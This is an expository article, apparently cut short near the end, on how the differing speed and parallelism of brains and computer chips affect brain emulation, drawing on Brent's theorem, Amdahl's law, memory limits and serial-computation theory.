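# Emulating neural computation on hardware of different speed and parallelism

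## Slow brains, fast chips and what it means to emulate one on the other

A human brain has tens of billions of nerve cells working at once, but none of them can signal more than about a thousand times a second. A computer chip has anywhere from a handful to some thousands of processing cores, each completing billions of steps a second. Emulating neural computation means making a computer do a brain's work, for instance by running a model of brain tissue on a supercomputer or building an AI system that matches a person at some task. How well the emulation works and how fast it runs depend on how far the computer's greater speed makes up for its lower parallelism, the number of operations it carries out at the same moment.

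### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes the standard signalling sequence. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and each signal nudges the voltage across the cell's membrane up or down. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps. This pulse, called a spike, travels along a fibre called the axon to its many endings, each of which faces another cell across a narrow gap, at a junction called a synapse. The spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross the gap and shift the receiving cell's voltage. Modellers often represent the size of this shift with a single number, the synaptic weight, and most neuroscientists think that brains learn largely by changing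 these weights. The delivery of one spike across one synapse is called a synaptic event, and many estimates of the brain's computing capacity start by counting these events.

Neurons also influence each other through chemicals that diffuse widely, direct electrical contacts and perhaps non-neuronal cells called glia. Most large models leave these out.

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons for the human brain is less certain than its popularity suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculates that this sample only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same counting method, supports an average between 61 and 73 billion, and all five counts were below the lowest in the earlier study. Nobody has explained the difference. This uncertainty hardly matters for comparisons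 of speed and parallelism, where the gaps can be as large as a factor of a million.

Synapse counts are a bigger problem. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. The best-measured part is the neocortex, the folded outer sheet, which has 164 trillion synapses, give or take 17%. If that count is right, the low end of the whole-brain range is too low. The cerebral cortex has only about 16 billion neurons, which works out to roughly 10,000 synapses each. The cerebellum has another 69 billion neurons in a tenth of the brain's volume.

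Neurons signal on a timescale of milliseconds. In *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018), Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo puts the highest firing rate at about 1,000 spikes a second and the fastest transmission across a chemical synapse at about one millisecond. He notes that some processes can be quicker, including electrical synapses and events inside a single dendrite. Typical firing rates are far below the maximum. Recordings from human cortex and hippocampus often average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, while Carlsmith estimates 0.1 to 1 for the brain as a whole. He bases this mainly on the brain's energy supply, which could not sustain much higher rates. Recorded averages may also be too high because electrodes may be more likely to detect active cells.

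### Clocks, lanes and memory

A processor times its operations with a clock, an electrical signal that ticks a few billion times a second (a few gigahertz). The simplest operations take one tick. Adding two floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation, typically takes several, so a chain of additions in which each needs the previous result runs at roughly a billion steps a second. That is a million times faster than a neuron's thousand steps a second, which is the speed gap people commonly quote.

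Luo's own figure is ten million, because he assumes a personal computer does 10 billion arithmetic operations a second. No ordinary processor has a clock that fast. A core reaches such rates by working on several operations at once, so the ratio he presents as one of speed already includes some parallelism.

Current hardware takes the mixing much further. The LX2 processor in LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, has 304 cores, each with extra circuitry that applies one instruction to a whole row or grid of numbers. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the peak arithmetic rate of a two-processor node as 120.6 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), or nearly 200 billion for each of its 608 cores. To reach that rate at a clock speed of two to four gigahertz, a core would have to finish 50 to 100 operations on every tick. This kind of parallel circuitry supplies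 most of a modern chip's arithmetic, but it helps only when the program has that many independent operations ready.

A processor also has to fetch data from separate memory, whereas a synapse stores its weight where the weight takes effect. Each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of fast memory, which delivers about 4 terabytes a second, and 256 gigabytes of slower memory. Reading all of the fast memory once takes about 8 milliseconds, eight times as long as the fastest chemical synapse needs to act. Messages between nodes add further delay. One hop across LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds, or about 3,200 cycles of a three-gigahertz core.

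So a chip can have enough arithmetic capacity and still sit idle. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the connections between processors, rather than raw processing, as the main hardware limits for models of mammal brains. A simple model of a mouse brain, for example, needs about 0.1 quadrillion FLOP/s, which a single top-end graphics processor (the kind of chip that runs most AI) can supply. But the model also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the processor they compare it with has 288 gigabytes.

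### Speed, width, work and depth

The *work* and *depth* of a job don't depend on who does it. Suppose making a sandwich takes five steps of equal length: butter the bread, slice the cheese, put the two together, cut, and wrap. Work is the total number of steps, here five. Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Two people can butter and slice at the same time, but the other three steps must come afterward in order, so the depth is four.

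The other terms describe the shop. *Serial speed* is how many steps, each dependent on the one before, it gets through in a given time. *Width* is how many steps it can carry out at once, which here means the number of cooks. *Latency* is the time from placing an order to receiving it, and *throughput* is how many sandwiches leave the counter per minute. Compare a shop that has one very quick cook with a shop that has ten slow ones:

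| | One fast cook | Ten slow cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 6 seconds | 1 minute |
| Width | 1 | 10 |
| Throughput | 2 sandwiches a minute | 2 sandwiches a minute |
| Latency, one sandwich | 30 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Latency, order of ten | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

An office that orders lunch for ten waits about as long at either shop. A customer who wants one sandwich waits eight times as long at the second, and hiring more slow cooks would not help, because two of them can already do all the steps that can happen at the same time. In general, no shop can fill an order in less time than the order's depth divided by the shop's serial speed, or the order's work divided by the shop's total steps per minute. Which limit matters depends on the order. FLOP/s measures throughput, so the two shops would score the same on it.

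A brain makes up for slow neurons by running billions of them in parallel. Luo's example is a tennis player returning a serve of up to 160 miles per hour. The player sees the ball, moves and swings within a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves time for at most a few hundred synapses in a row (the starting point of what computer scientists call the hundred-step argument). Parallel circuits in the retina extract the ball's position, direction and speed within two or three synapses. Parallelism also compensates for imprecise neurons. If one neuron represents a quantity to within 1 part in 100, a neuron that averages a hundred such inputs can reach 1 part in 1,000, provided that their errors are independent. A chip gets the same improvement by using three or four more bits per number.

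### Three things people call emulation

The most literal aim is to reproduce a brain's activity step by step. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for this. In their usage, which follows a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, a simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. (Computer scientists often use "simulate" for any machine that reproduces another's steps, which is close to the opposite convention.)

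Feng and colleagues show how far this aim has come in scale, with a program that models 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million LineShine cores. Each neuron simply adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold. Brain scans determine how many neurons each small block of the model contains and how strongly blocks connect, but the weights and delays of individual synapses are drawn at random, and the synapses never change. The machine therefore simulates a network of human size, not any particular person's brain. Even the size is debatable, because 100 trillion synapses is fewer than the estimate for the neocortex alone.

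More hardware would not supply the measurements needed to set a model's parameters. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, a trivial load for any modern chip, and biologists have had its wiring map since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, and five years later Zanichelli and colleagues cited only models that reproduce specific behaviours. Hardware speed and parallelism determine how fast an emulation runs once somebody knows what to emulate. For the human brain, that is probably a few decades off, according to *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), an article from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute that contributed to the survey.

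A looser aim is to reproduce what a brain can do, by any method. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain performs, given the right software. He compares this to estimating how many bricks are enough to build a bridge when you know of only one existing bridge. You can count its bricks, or work out how many bricks would do the job of its steel. That number would be enough, but the minimum may be far lower, since the existing bridge may be inefficient. His sample tasks also have deadlines, such as an hour to write code that solves a complex problem or a week to review a scientific paper. Deadlines limit latency, so FLOP/s alone don't determine whether a machine will meet them.

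Running an artificial neural network is different again. Such a network consists of layers of simple units, each of which typically takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before and outputs one number. Most such networks have no spikes and don't need to keep pace with biological time. Max Schons, who led the survey, told the Allen Institute that large language models are brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some human behaviour, but that they do not process information with the brain's architecture. When such a network does well at a human task, the amount of computation it uses is evidence about Carlsmith's question, but very weak evidence about how much computation copying a brain would take. Likewise, CerebroSim's hardware needs are weak evidence about Carlsmith's question, because CerebroSim follows every neuron, and a program that only had to return a good answer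 could skip most of that work.

The aim also determines what sets a computation's depth, the number of steps that must run in sequence. In a step-by-step emulation, the biology sets the depth, because each modelled millisecond depends on earlier ones. An artificial network has the depth its designers gave it. If any method of performing the task is acceptable, nobody knows the minimum depth.

### Two directions

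A fast serial machine can in principle do the work of a slow parallel one, just as one quick cook can replace ten slow ones by making each sandwich in turn, if there is somewhere to put the half-made ones. A core a million times faster than a neuron could update a million modelled neurons in the time each of them takes to act, if each update took one step and memory could keep up. Neither condition holds automatically, and the brain has 86,000 times that many neurons, each with thousands of synapses.

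Depth limits how well a slow, wide machine can do the work of a fast, narrow one. If every step needs the result of the one before, additional units do not help, and the job takes as long as it would on one slow unit. It is an open question how many useful computations are really like that, and how many only look serial because of how they were written.

AI forecasters care about speed and parallelism because some of them use the brain as a yardstick. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based well-known forecasts on when computers would equal the brain in raw power. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published Carlsmith's study, wanted a figure for brain-equivalent compute, meaning enough computing capacity to do what a brain does, to help estimate when training systems with that capacity would become feasible. Carlsmith expresses the figure in FLOP/s and assumes that memory and communication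 keep pace. Two machines that meet it could still take vastly different amounts of time to produce a single answer. The evidence on how much this matters includes theorems, measurements of brains, timed simulations, capacity estimates, the speeds of working AI systems and the forecasting models themselves. A theorem applies to every machine that fits its assumptions, whereas a benchmark covers only one program on one machine. The forecasts combine both kinds of evidence with a good deal of judgement.

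## Theory: when a fast, narrow machine can simulate a slow, wide one

A fast machine with few processors can simulate a slower machine with many by doing their work in turn. A short proof shows this and limits how much longer the work can take. The proof ignores the time data spend travelling between memory and processor. Later theorems include that time, which increases the narrow machine's slowdown in some cases but not in others.

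### Brent's theorem

Richard Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), wanted to know how quickly several processors, working together, could evaluate a long formula. On the way he proved a lemma that applies to any computation. Suppose a computation has work W and depth D, and each operation takes one time step. Then p processors can finish it in at most

D + (W − D)/p steps.

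Textbooks often use the slightly looser form W/p + D.

To prove Brent's bound, we sort the operations into levels. Level one holds the operations that need no earlier result, level two holds those that need only results from level one, and so on up to level D. Operations within a level don't depend on each other, so the processors can run them in any order, p at a time. A level with s operations takes s/p steps, rounded up. The rounding adds at most 1 − 1/p of a step, because at worst the final batch contains a single operation. Over all the levels, the s/p terms add up to W/p and the rounding adds at most D(1 − 1/p), so the total is at most W/p + D(1 − 1/p), which is Brent's bound.

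An order of ten sandwiches takes 50 steps in four levels: 20 buttering and slicing jobs, then ten each of assembling, cutting and wrapping. Three cooks need seven rounds for the first level and four for each of the others, for a total of 19. Brent's bound is 4 + 46/3, or about 19.3 rounds.

No schedule can beat either W/p or D, the two limits from the sandwich shops. Working level by level takes at most W/p + D, which is no more than twice the larger limit, so it never takes more than twice as long as the best possible schedule. The average number of operations per level is W/D, which Bilardi, Pietracaprina and Pucci (2006) call the degree of parallelism in *Decomposable BSP*. The running time is close to W/p when a machine has far fewer processors than this, because nearly all of them stay busy, and close to D when it has far more, because most of them are idle.

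With a single processor, Brent's bound is W. A machine with P processors completes at most P × T operations in T steps, so one processor of the same speed can do the same work in at most P × T steps. It is at most P times slower, and the gap is smaller if some of the P processors were sometimes idle. The same reasoning applies to a machine with a few processors that each simulate several. *Parallel algorithms in linear algebra* (2010) adds the condition that each real processor must have enough memory for all the processors it simulates.

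If the single processor also runs each step k times as fast, its slowdown is at most P/k. So a fast, narrow machine keeps up with a slow, wide one if it is faster by at least the factor by which it is narrower.

### Eighty-six billion neurons, a few at a time

A model of the human brain that updates each of 86 billion neurons 1,000 times a second, about once per shortest synaptic delay, performs 8.6 × 10^13 updates a second. A lane is a circuit that performs one update at a time, here assumed to run at 2 gigahertz and finish an update on every clock cycle.

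| Lanes | Updates per second | Time to simulate one second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^9 | 43,000 seconds (about 12 hours) |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^13 | 4.3 seconds |
| 100,000 | 2 × 10^14 | 0.43 seconds |

The machine breaks even at 43,000 lanes. Depth hardly matters at this scale. If each simulated millisecond is one level, it contains 86 billion independent updates, which 100,000 lanes can complete in 860,000 cycles. Rounding up to a whole number of cycles adds at most one cycle per level.

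In time-multiplexing, one circuit updates many simulated neurons in turn. Memory stores each neuron's state, which in the simplest models is little more than a voltage. The circuit loads the first neuron's voltage and any input it has received, computes the new voltage, compares it with the threshold, writes the result back and moves on to the next neuron. If a neuron fires, the circuit queues the spike for the neurons that will receive it in the next round. Once the circuit has updated every neuron, simulated time advances by a millisecond. A 2-gigahertz circuit runs two million cycles per millisecond, so it can simulate two million neurons in real time if each update takes one cycle, or 20,000 if each takes a hundred.

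The order in which the machine updates the neurons doesn't affect the result, because no neuron uses another neuron's output from the same round. This is compatible with biology because even the fastest chemical synapses take about a millisecond to pass on a signal. A model that included electrical synapses, which are faster, might need shorter rounds and so more updates per simulated second.

Végh (2019), in *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks*, objects to simulating neurons in rounds. He points out that a living brain has no central clock, whereas simulators put every neuron on a shared time grid, commonly of one millisecond, and no processor can start the next round until the grid allows it. He thinks this grid, together with Amdahl's law (the serial part of a job limits how much parallelism can speed it up), explains why large simulators perform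 so far below what their hardware would suggest.

Whether the waiting matters depends on how much computing each round contains. Bilardi and colleagues describe the bulk synchronous parallel model, a standard way to estimate how long a round takes. It adds the time of the longest computation on any one processor, a set time for each message that the busiest processor sends or receives, and a fixed time for synchronizing all the processors. For the fixed time, we can use Végh's estimate that a signal needs about a microsecond to cross a stadium-sized supercomputer and return, which is 2,000 cycles at 2 gigahertz. We leave out the time for messages.

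With 100,000 lanes, the 2,000 cycles lengthen each round by about a quarter of one percent. With a billion lanes, each round has 86 cycles of computing and 2,000 of waiting, so the lanes are idle 96% of the time. The machine would still run almost 1,000 times faster than the brain, but increasing the count to 86 billion lanes, one per neuron, would make it only about 4% faster. Végh's grid is therefore a small problem for a simulation that only has to match biological speed, but it becomes serious when the goal is to run a brain model thousands of times faster.

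The example leaves out synaptic events. If neurons average one spike a second, 100 trillion synapses handle 10^14 events a second, slightly more than the number of neuron updates. That would double the work if an event took one cycle, and events also put more load on memory.

### The distance to memory

Brent's main simplification, which he states openly, is to ignore the time for accessing data, storing results and communicating between processors. The random access machine, the usual model for analysing ordinary programs, has the same simplification, since any memory cell can be reached in one step, however large the memory. Time-multiplexing relies heavily on this assumption because one circuit must reach the stored state of every neuron it serves.

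No physical machine can meet the assumption of constant memory access time at every size. *Efficient Execution of Sequential Instruction Streams by Physical Machines*, Milani's doctoral thesis at the University of Padova, derives this from two principles: a given space can hold only so many bits, and information can travel only so fast. The radius of a memory of M bits therefore grows at least as fast as the cube root of M, or the square root on a flat chip, and the delay in reaching the far cells grows with the radius. The delay doubles when memory grows fourfold on a flat chip or eightfold in a solid block. At 2 gigahertz, light covers 15 centimetres per cycle, so a processor can fetch data within one cycle from at most 7.5 centimetres away, since the signal must travel both ways.

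Milani notes that present machines are still far from these limits. Their memory delays are long anyway, for engineering reasons. *Scalability of Architectures and Algorithms under Fundamental Constraints* (Bilardi, 2024) puts a fetch from main memory at around 100 cycles and one from disk at around a million. If the single lane in the example waited 100 cycles for each neuron's voltage, simulating a second of brain activity would take about 50 days instead of 12 hours.

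A processor can avoid waiting for each memory access by requesting data long before it needs them, so that many requests are in transit at once. This is called pipelining. The processor can also keep the data it uses most in a small, fast memory nearby. Bilardi reports that with pipelined memory, the average time per instruction stays constant as memory grows for matrix addition and multiplication, Fourier transforms and several other regular programs. Neuron updates are regular in the same way, because the circuit visits the neurons in a fixed order. It can therefore request the voltage of neuron 101 while it is still working on neuron 1.

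Delivering spikes is less orderly. The program cannot determine which neurons will fire until it has updated them. For each neuron that fires, it must fetch a list of the receiving neurons and then use each entry as the address of another fetch. Milani calls this an address dependence. It is much slower than an ordinary dependence because it requires a memory access, whereas in an ordinary dependence the processor can pass a result directly to the next operation. When many neurons fire in the same round, a well-written program can overlap the memory accesses.

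Limited memory can break the rule that P processors are at most P times as fast as one. *A Parallel Space Saving Algorithm For Frequent Items* (2014) reports speedups in tests slightly greater than the number of processors, and attributes them to the machine's layers of memory. Each added processor brings its own fast memory. In extreme cases, a single machine runs out of main memory and must swap data to disk, while a parallel machine does not.

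*Red-Blue Pebbling with Multiple Processors* (2024) gives a theoretical example in which a second processor helps even though only one calculation can be done at a time. Each calculation needs the previous result and one of two groups of d inputs, alternating between the groups. A single processor with room for only one group in its fast memory has to load d values for every calculation. Two such processors can keep one group each and pass only the latest result back and forth. This avoids almost all the loading, so for large d they finish much more than twice as fast.

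### When messages travel at bounded speed

In *Processor-Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation* (1995), Gianfranco Bilardi and Franco Preparata studied machines in which processors form a line or a flat grid and messages travel at a limited speed. They found that a machine simulating one with more processors can slow down by more than the ratio of the processor counts, so ten times as many processors can be more than ten times as fast. The paper presents simulations that achieve particular running times, and its companion, *Lower bounds to processor-time tradeoffs under bounded-speed message propagation* (1995), gives matching lower limits, so better programming cannot remove the extra slowdown.

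The extra time comes from moving data. Suppose 1,000 tiny processors in a row, each with one memory cell, exchange values with their neighbours at every step, and each step takes one clock tick. A single processor simulates them from the end of a row of 1,000 memory cells, where data moves one cell per tick. If it waits for each value before requesting the next, it waits 500 ticks on average, even counting only the return trip. Simulating one step of the original machine then takes 500,000 ticks, compared with 1,000 under Brent's theorem. Arranging the cells in a square grid brings them closer to the processor and cuts the average wait to about 30 ticks.

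The processor can recover much of the loss by changing the order of the work. In the simulated row, a change in one cell can affect only its neighbours at the next step, so a stretch of 100 cells can run for dozens of steps before anything from outside reaches its middle. The processor can copy the stretch into its nearest memory and advance the middle part by many steps before moving on. Bilardi and Preparata use a divide-and-conquer technique of this kind, splitting the computation into pieces that exchange few values. This approach is less useful for a model of brain tissue, because a cortical neuron gets some of its thousands of inputs from distant regions, so no block of tissue can run by itself for long. Spikes do take several milliseconds to travel along long axons, which lets a block run a little longer before it needs those distant inputs.

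Bilardi and colleagues later found a smaller slowdown by assuming that distance delays the wide machine as well. In their model, processors form nested clusters, and exchanges take longer in larger clusters. The result assumes that each of n simulated processors has only a small, fixed amount of memory, and that the narrow machine's memory delays grow at the same rate as the wide machine's communication delays. One processor can then simulate all n with a slowdown proportional to n, so distance adds only a constant factor.

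Their method time-multiplexes the simulated processors in a carefully chosen order. The program moves each processor's data in turn into the fastest part of memory, does that processor's calculations, and then delivers the messages. Where it can, it runs one cluster for several rounds before starting the next, so the data of processors that communicate closely stay in fast memory.

The results are compatible because the models assume different communication delays in the wide machine. On the grid, two adjacent processors always exchange a message in one step, but in the cluster model the same exchange takes much longer if a boundary between large clusters separates the processors. The wide machine is therefore slower in the cluster model, so the narrow machine can match its speed more easily.

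Distance delays signals in a brain too, and far more than in a computer. A signal in a cable travels about 200 kilometres in the millisecond that a spike needs to cross a synapse. An emulation that only has to match biological speed can therefore tolerate the travel time of any one message, even across a large building. The amount of data that must move in each millisecond is a bigger problem.

The same physics limits how wide a machine can usefully be. Bilardi and Preparata (1993), in *Horizons of Parallel Computation*, concluded that at the physical limits the only designs that keep scaling are those made of fixed-size modules connected to their neighbours, as in a square mesh. A third dimension, which brains have and most chips barely use, helps somewhat. *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) identifies ways of multiplying matrices and solving mazes that are useful in a three-dimensional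 machine but not on the surface of a chip.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

An adder is a tiny circuit whose signals travel a fraction of a millimetre, while a number from main memory travels centimetres, through several switches and across the edge of a chip. To send a bit down a wire, a circuit has to charge the wire, and a wire ten times as long takes roughly ten times as much energy to charge. Pipelining can hide the delay of the longer trip, but the circuit still uses the extra energy.

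The chip's edge also restricts the flow of data. Bilardi estimates that a chip can exchange data with the outside at only a hundredth to a thousandth of the rate at which data can cross its interior. When off-the-shelf microprocessors ran at 16 megahertz, Kung had already observed in *Memory Requirements for Balanced Computer Architectures* that designers could easily supply enough arithmetic capacity but struggled to move information to and from it fast enough. Bilardi also gives a theorem that, for most computations, the share of total resources used to transport information rather than process it approaches one as components approach their physical limits and machines grow.

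Updating a neuron takes little arithmetic for each byte moved to or from memory. If a neuron's state is a single four-byte number that the circuit reads and writes once per update, 8.6 × 10^13 updates a second require about 690 terabytes of memory traffic a second, some 170 times what the fast memory of one LX2 processor delivers. Matrix multiplication needs much less memory traffic per operation, because the chip can use each number many times after loading it.

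Bilardi writes the condition for a well-balanced chip as an equation:

w/F = I/b.

Here w is the number of operations in a block of work, F the number of operations the chip completes per cycle, I the amount of data that must cross the chip's edge for that block, and b the amount that can cross per cycle. If the left side is smaller, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. More memory on the chip usually lowers I, because the chip can reuse data instead of fetching them again. In a millisecond-by-millisecond simulation, though, the circuit uses each neuron's voltage once per step and doesn't need it again until it has updated all its other neurons. Extra memory therefore reduces this traffic only if it is large enough to hold the voltages between steps.

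Synaptic weights pose the same problem on a larger scale, since there are at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. To avoid it, a brain must build a separate synapse to hold every weight. A computer with separate memory can share one arithmetic circuit among millions of simulated neurons, but it has to move their data to the circuit and back in every round.

### Possible in principle, but how fast?

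Given enough memory and time, one processor can carry out any computation that proceeds in discrete steps, however wide the machine that first ran it. Moving data over longer distances adds time but never makes the computation impossible. In *Unconventional Wisdom*, Akl (2018) argues that this does not cover every problem, and describes unusual ones that he believes a machine can solve only in parallel. Brent's theorem assumes that each input is still there when the processor gets to it, so it does not apply to tasks whose inputs change or vanish first. A brain in a living body faces such tasks, since light reaches the whole retina at once. An emulation can handle them by recording the incoming signals and processing them in turn, provided it does not keep falling further behind.

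The theorems are much less informative about actual running times. Brent's bound is exact only for a machine in which communication takes no time. The results that include distance give only the rate of growth, so a slowdown "proportional to n" could mean 2n or 200n. The constant depends on how many cycles an update takes, how many synaptic events come with it and how often the processor waits for data.

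Végh's comparison of two standard supercomputer tests suggests how large this loss could be. One test reuses data heavily and the other exchanges data intensively, and he reports that machines are 100 to 1,000 times less efficient on the second. He expects neural simulations to resemble the second test, because simulated neurons constantly exchange data. If the 100,000 lanes in the example lost that much efficiency, they would run 43 to 430 times slower than the brain instead of about twice as fast. This estimate comes from an analogy between kinds of program rather than from timing a brain model, and a program that keeps its data close to its processors could do much better.

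## Theory: when a slow, wide machine cannot replace a fast, narrow one

However many processors a machine has, it needs at least as many steps as the job's depth. If each step is slow, the job can take a long time.

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, eight rules determine each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. All the cells can update at once, but no step can start until the previous one is complete. Running a million cells for a million steps in this way takes 10^12 updates at a depth of one million. A machine whose units, like neurons, manage 1,000 steps a second needs at least 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), even if it has a trillion units. One core that makes a billion updates a second also needs 1,000 seconds to do all 10^12 updates.

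The two machines take the same time because the core is a million times as fast as the slow units and each level contains a million updates. In general, a core k times as fast as the slow units finishes in the time of W/k slow steps, while the wide machine needs at least D. If we ignore memory delays, the single core therefore finishes first whenever the degree of parallelism, W/D, is smaller than k. With only 1,000 cells in the row, the core would take one second and the wide machine would still take 17 minutes.

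A brain model has 86 billion updates per level, which is why one core falls so far behind. The model is also deep, since an hour of brain activity in one-millisecond steps makes 3.6 million levels. If each unit needs a millisecond per step, no number of units could simulate that hour in less than an hour unless somebody found a way to skip levels.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, set out his law in 1967. If a share f of the work must run on one processor and the rest divides evenly among p processors, the speedup is

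1/(f + (1 − f)/p).

Suppose a job takes an hour on one processor and 5% of it, or three minutes, is serial. Twenty processors cut the other 57 minutes to just under three, so the job takes about six minutes and runs about ten times as fast. A million processors cut the 57 minutes to almost nothing, but the three serial minutes remain, so the speedup can never exceed 20.

John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people usually use a larger machine to run a larger job, such as a weather model with a finer grid, in the same time. The parallel part of the job grows with the machine, while the serial part, such as loading the program and reading the input, often stays about the same. If the serial part takes a fraction f of the running time on a machine with p processors, a single processor would need f + (1 − f)p times as long for the same enlarged job. When f is 5%, that is 0.05 + 0.95p times as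 long.

| Processors | Speedup, fixed job (Amdahl) | Speedup, job that grows with the machine (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 950,000 |

Both formulas are correct. Gustafson's column may apply when someone wants to model a larger piece of brain tissue at the same speed, but Amdahl's applies when they want to run the same piece faster. Gustafson also assumes that a problem gets wider as it gets larger, which depends on how it grows. Adding cells to Rule 110 adds width, but running it for longer adds only depth.

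### A billion squarings

In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed a puzzle to keep a message locked until a certain amount of computing time had passed. Almost none of the work of solving it can be done in parallel. The solver squares the number 2, divides by a large number n and keeps the remainder, then does the same to that remainder, and so on, squaring t times in all. The last remainder is the key to the message.

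If t is a billion, a machine that does one squaring per millisecond takes a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At one squaring per microsecond, it takes 17 minutes. Adding more machines of the same speed doesn't help, because each squaring uses the remainder from the previous one. Width helps only within a single squaring, where circuits can work on many digits of a long multiplication at once, which makes each squaring faster but doesn't reduce the number of squarings.

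The person who sets the puzzle has a shortcut. The number n is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and anyone who knows them can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If n has 2,000 binary digits, this cuts a billion squarings to a few thousand. A solver who factored n could do the same, and many computers can share the work of factoring, but for large enough n the known factoring methods would take far longer than the squarings. Nobody has proved that there is no other shortcut, so the minimum depth for a solver without the factors could be less than the billion steps of the best known method.

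### P, NC and the circuit value problem

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and hardware problems need, has a general version of this question. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class NC contains the problems that a parallel machine can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of n, if its number of processors can grow as a power of n. Adding n numbers is in NC. For a million numbers, half a million adders sum them in pairs, then half as many sum the results, and after 20 rounds one number is left.

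Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of all the others in turn. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NC, meaning that some problems in P have no fast parallel method, but nobody has proved it. Every claim that a problem in P is "inherently serial" in this sense depends on this conjecture or a similar one.

The best candidates are the P-complete problems. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it, so a fast parallel method for any P-complete problem would give one for all of P. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses the circuit value problem as the standard example. The input is a diagram of logic gates with a 0 or 1 for each input wire, and the task is to find the output. One processor can solve it by evaluating the gates one by one, each after the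 gates that feed it. Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that the problem is P-complete. The proof works because a circuit can represent every step a computer takes while running a program, so a fast way to evaluate circuits would speed up programs of every kind.

Physical systems can be just as hard to predict. Liu and colleagues cite a design by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli that can carry out any computation using billiard balls that bounce off walls and each other. A program that could always skip ahead to the balls' final positions could also skip ahead in any computation. The same reasoning covers spiking neural networks, since a model neuron that fires at a threshold can act as a logic gate. The argument applies to these networks in general, so a particular brain or task may still be much more predictable.

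These classes are a rough guide to real machines. An algorithm that needs n³ processors can still count as NC, but for a million inputs that is 10^18 processors, about ten million times the number of neurons in a human brain. A problem can also be inherently serial and still allow many operations to run in parallel at each step. Liu and colleagues classify Rule 110 as inherently serial, yet a million of its cells can update at once. Nobody has shown that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner's puzzle is P-complete, so a proof that P ≠ NC would not by itself show that the puzzle is safe from parallel speedup.

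### Ways around depth, and what they cost

A lookup table replaces a long computation with a single memory access by storing answers computed in advance for every possible input. The table doubles in size with every added bit of input. For a function of one 32-bit number it has about 4.3 billion entries, which fit in a computer's memory, but for a 64-bit number it has 18 billion billion, which is too many to store. Filling in the table also still requires doing the serial work.

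A wide machine could also guess every possible history of a process and check them all at once, since checking one step requires only the states before and after it. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. A process with 100 steps and two possible outcomes per step has 2^100 histories, or about 10^30. Liu and colleagues note that random guessing has the same problem, because the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the chain. They cite many similar results for neural networks, in which a shallower network can replace a deeper one only if it is exponentially wider.

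Approximation can take much less computation. A program that plans a robot's movements can look 20 steps ahead and estimate the rest, which caps the depth at 20 but leads to some bad decisions. Whether this works depends on how quickly small errors grow. Liu and colleagues prove that for some artificial decision problems even an approximately optimal choice is inherently serial, under the usual assumption about P, so approximation does not always help.

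The best escape is an algorithm that never had the depth in the first place. Consider a bank account that earns a different rate of interest each month and receives a different deposit. To find the balance after a million months, the obvious method takes a million steps in order. But each month has the form "multiply by a, then add b", and two such months combine into a single rule of the same form:

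a₂(a₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)x + (a₂b₁ + b₂).

A parallel machine can combine the months in pairs, then combine those pairs in pairs, and so on, reaching the answer in about 20 rounds, but it does about 50% more arithmetic than the serial method. The main result of Brent's 1974 paper is a similar method for long formulas, including those with deeply nested brackets.

This works because the combined rule is no more complicated than the originals. While a simple model neuron leaks and adds up inputs, its voltage follows a rule like the bank account's, so a simulator can skip over quiet stretches. Skipping past the threshold is harder, because the neuron either fires or doesn't, and the result changes what every receiving neuron does next.

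### Depth in artificial networks

Most large language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer passes all its input tokens through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, at the same time. This parallelism suits wide hardware, but the fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps the network can take before it produces its next token.

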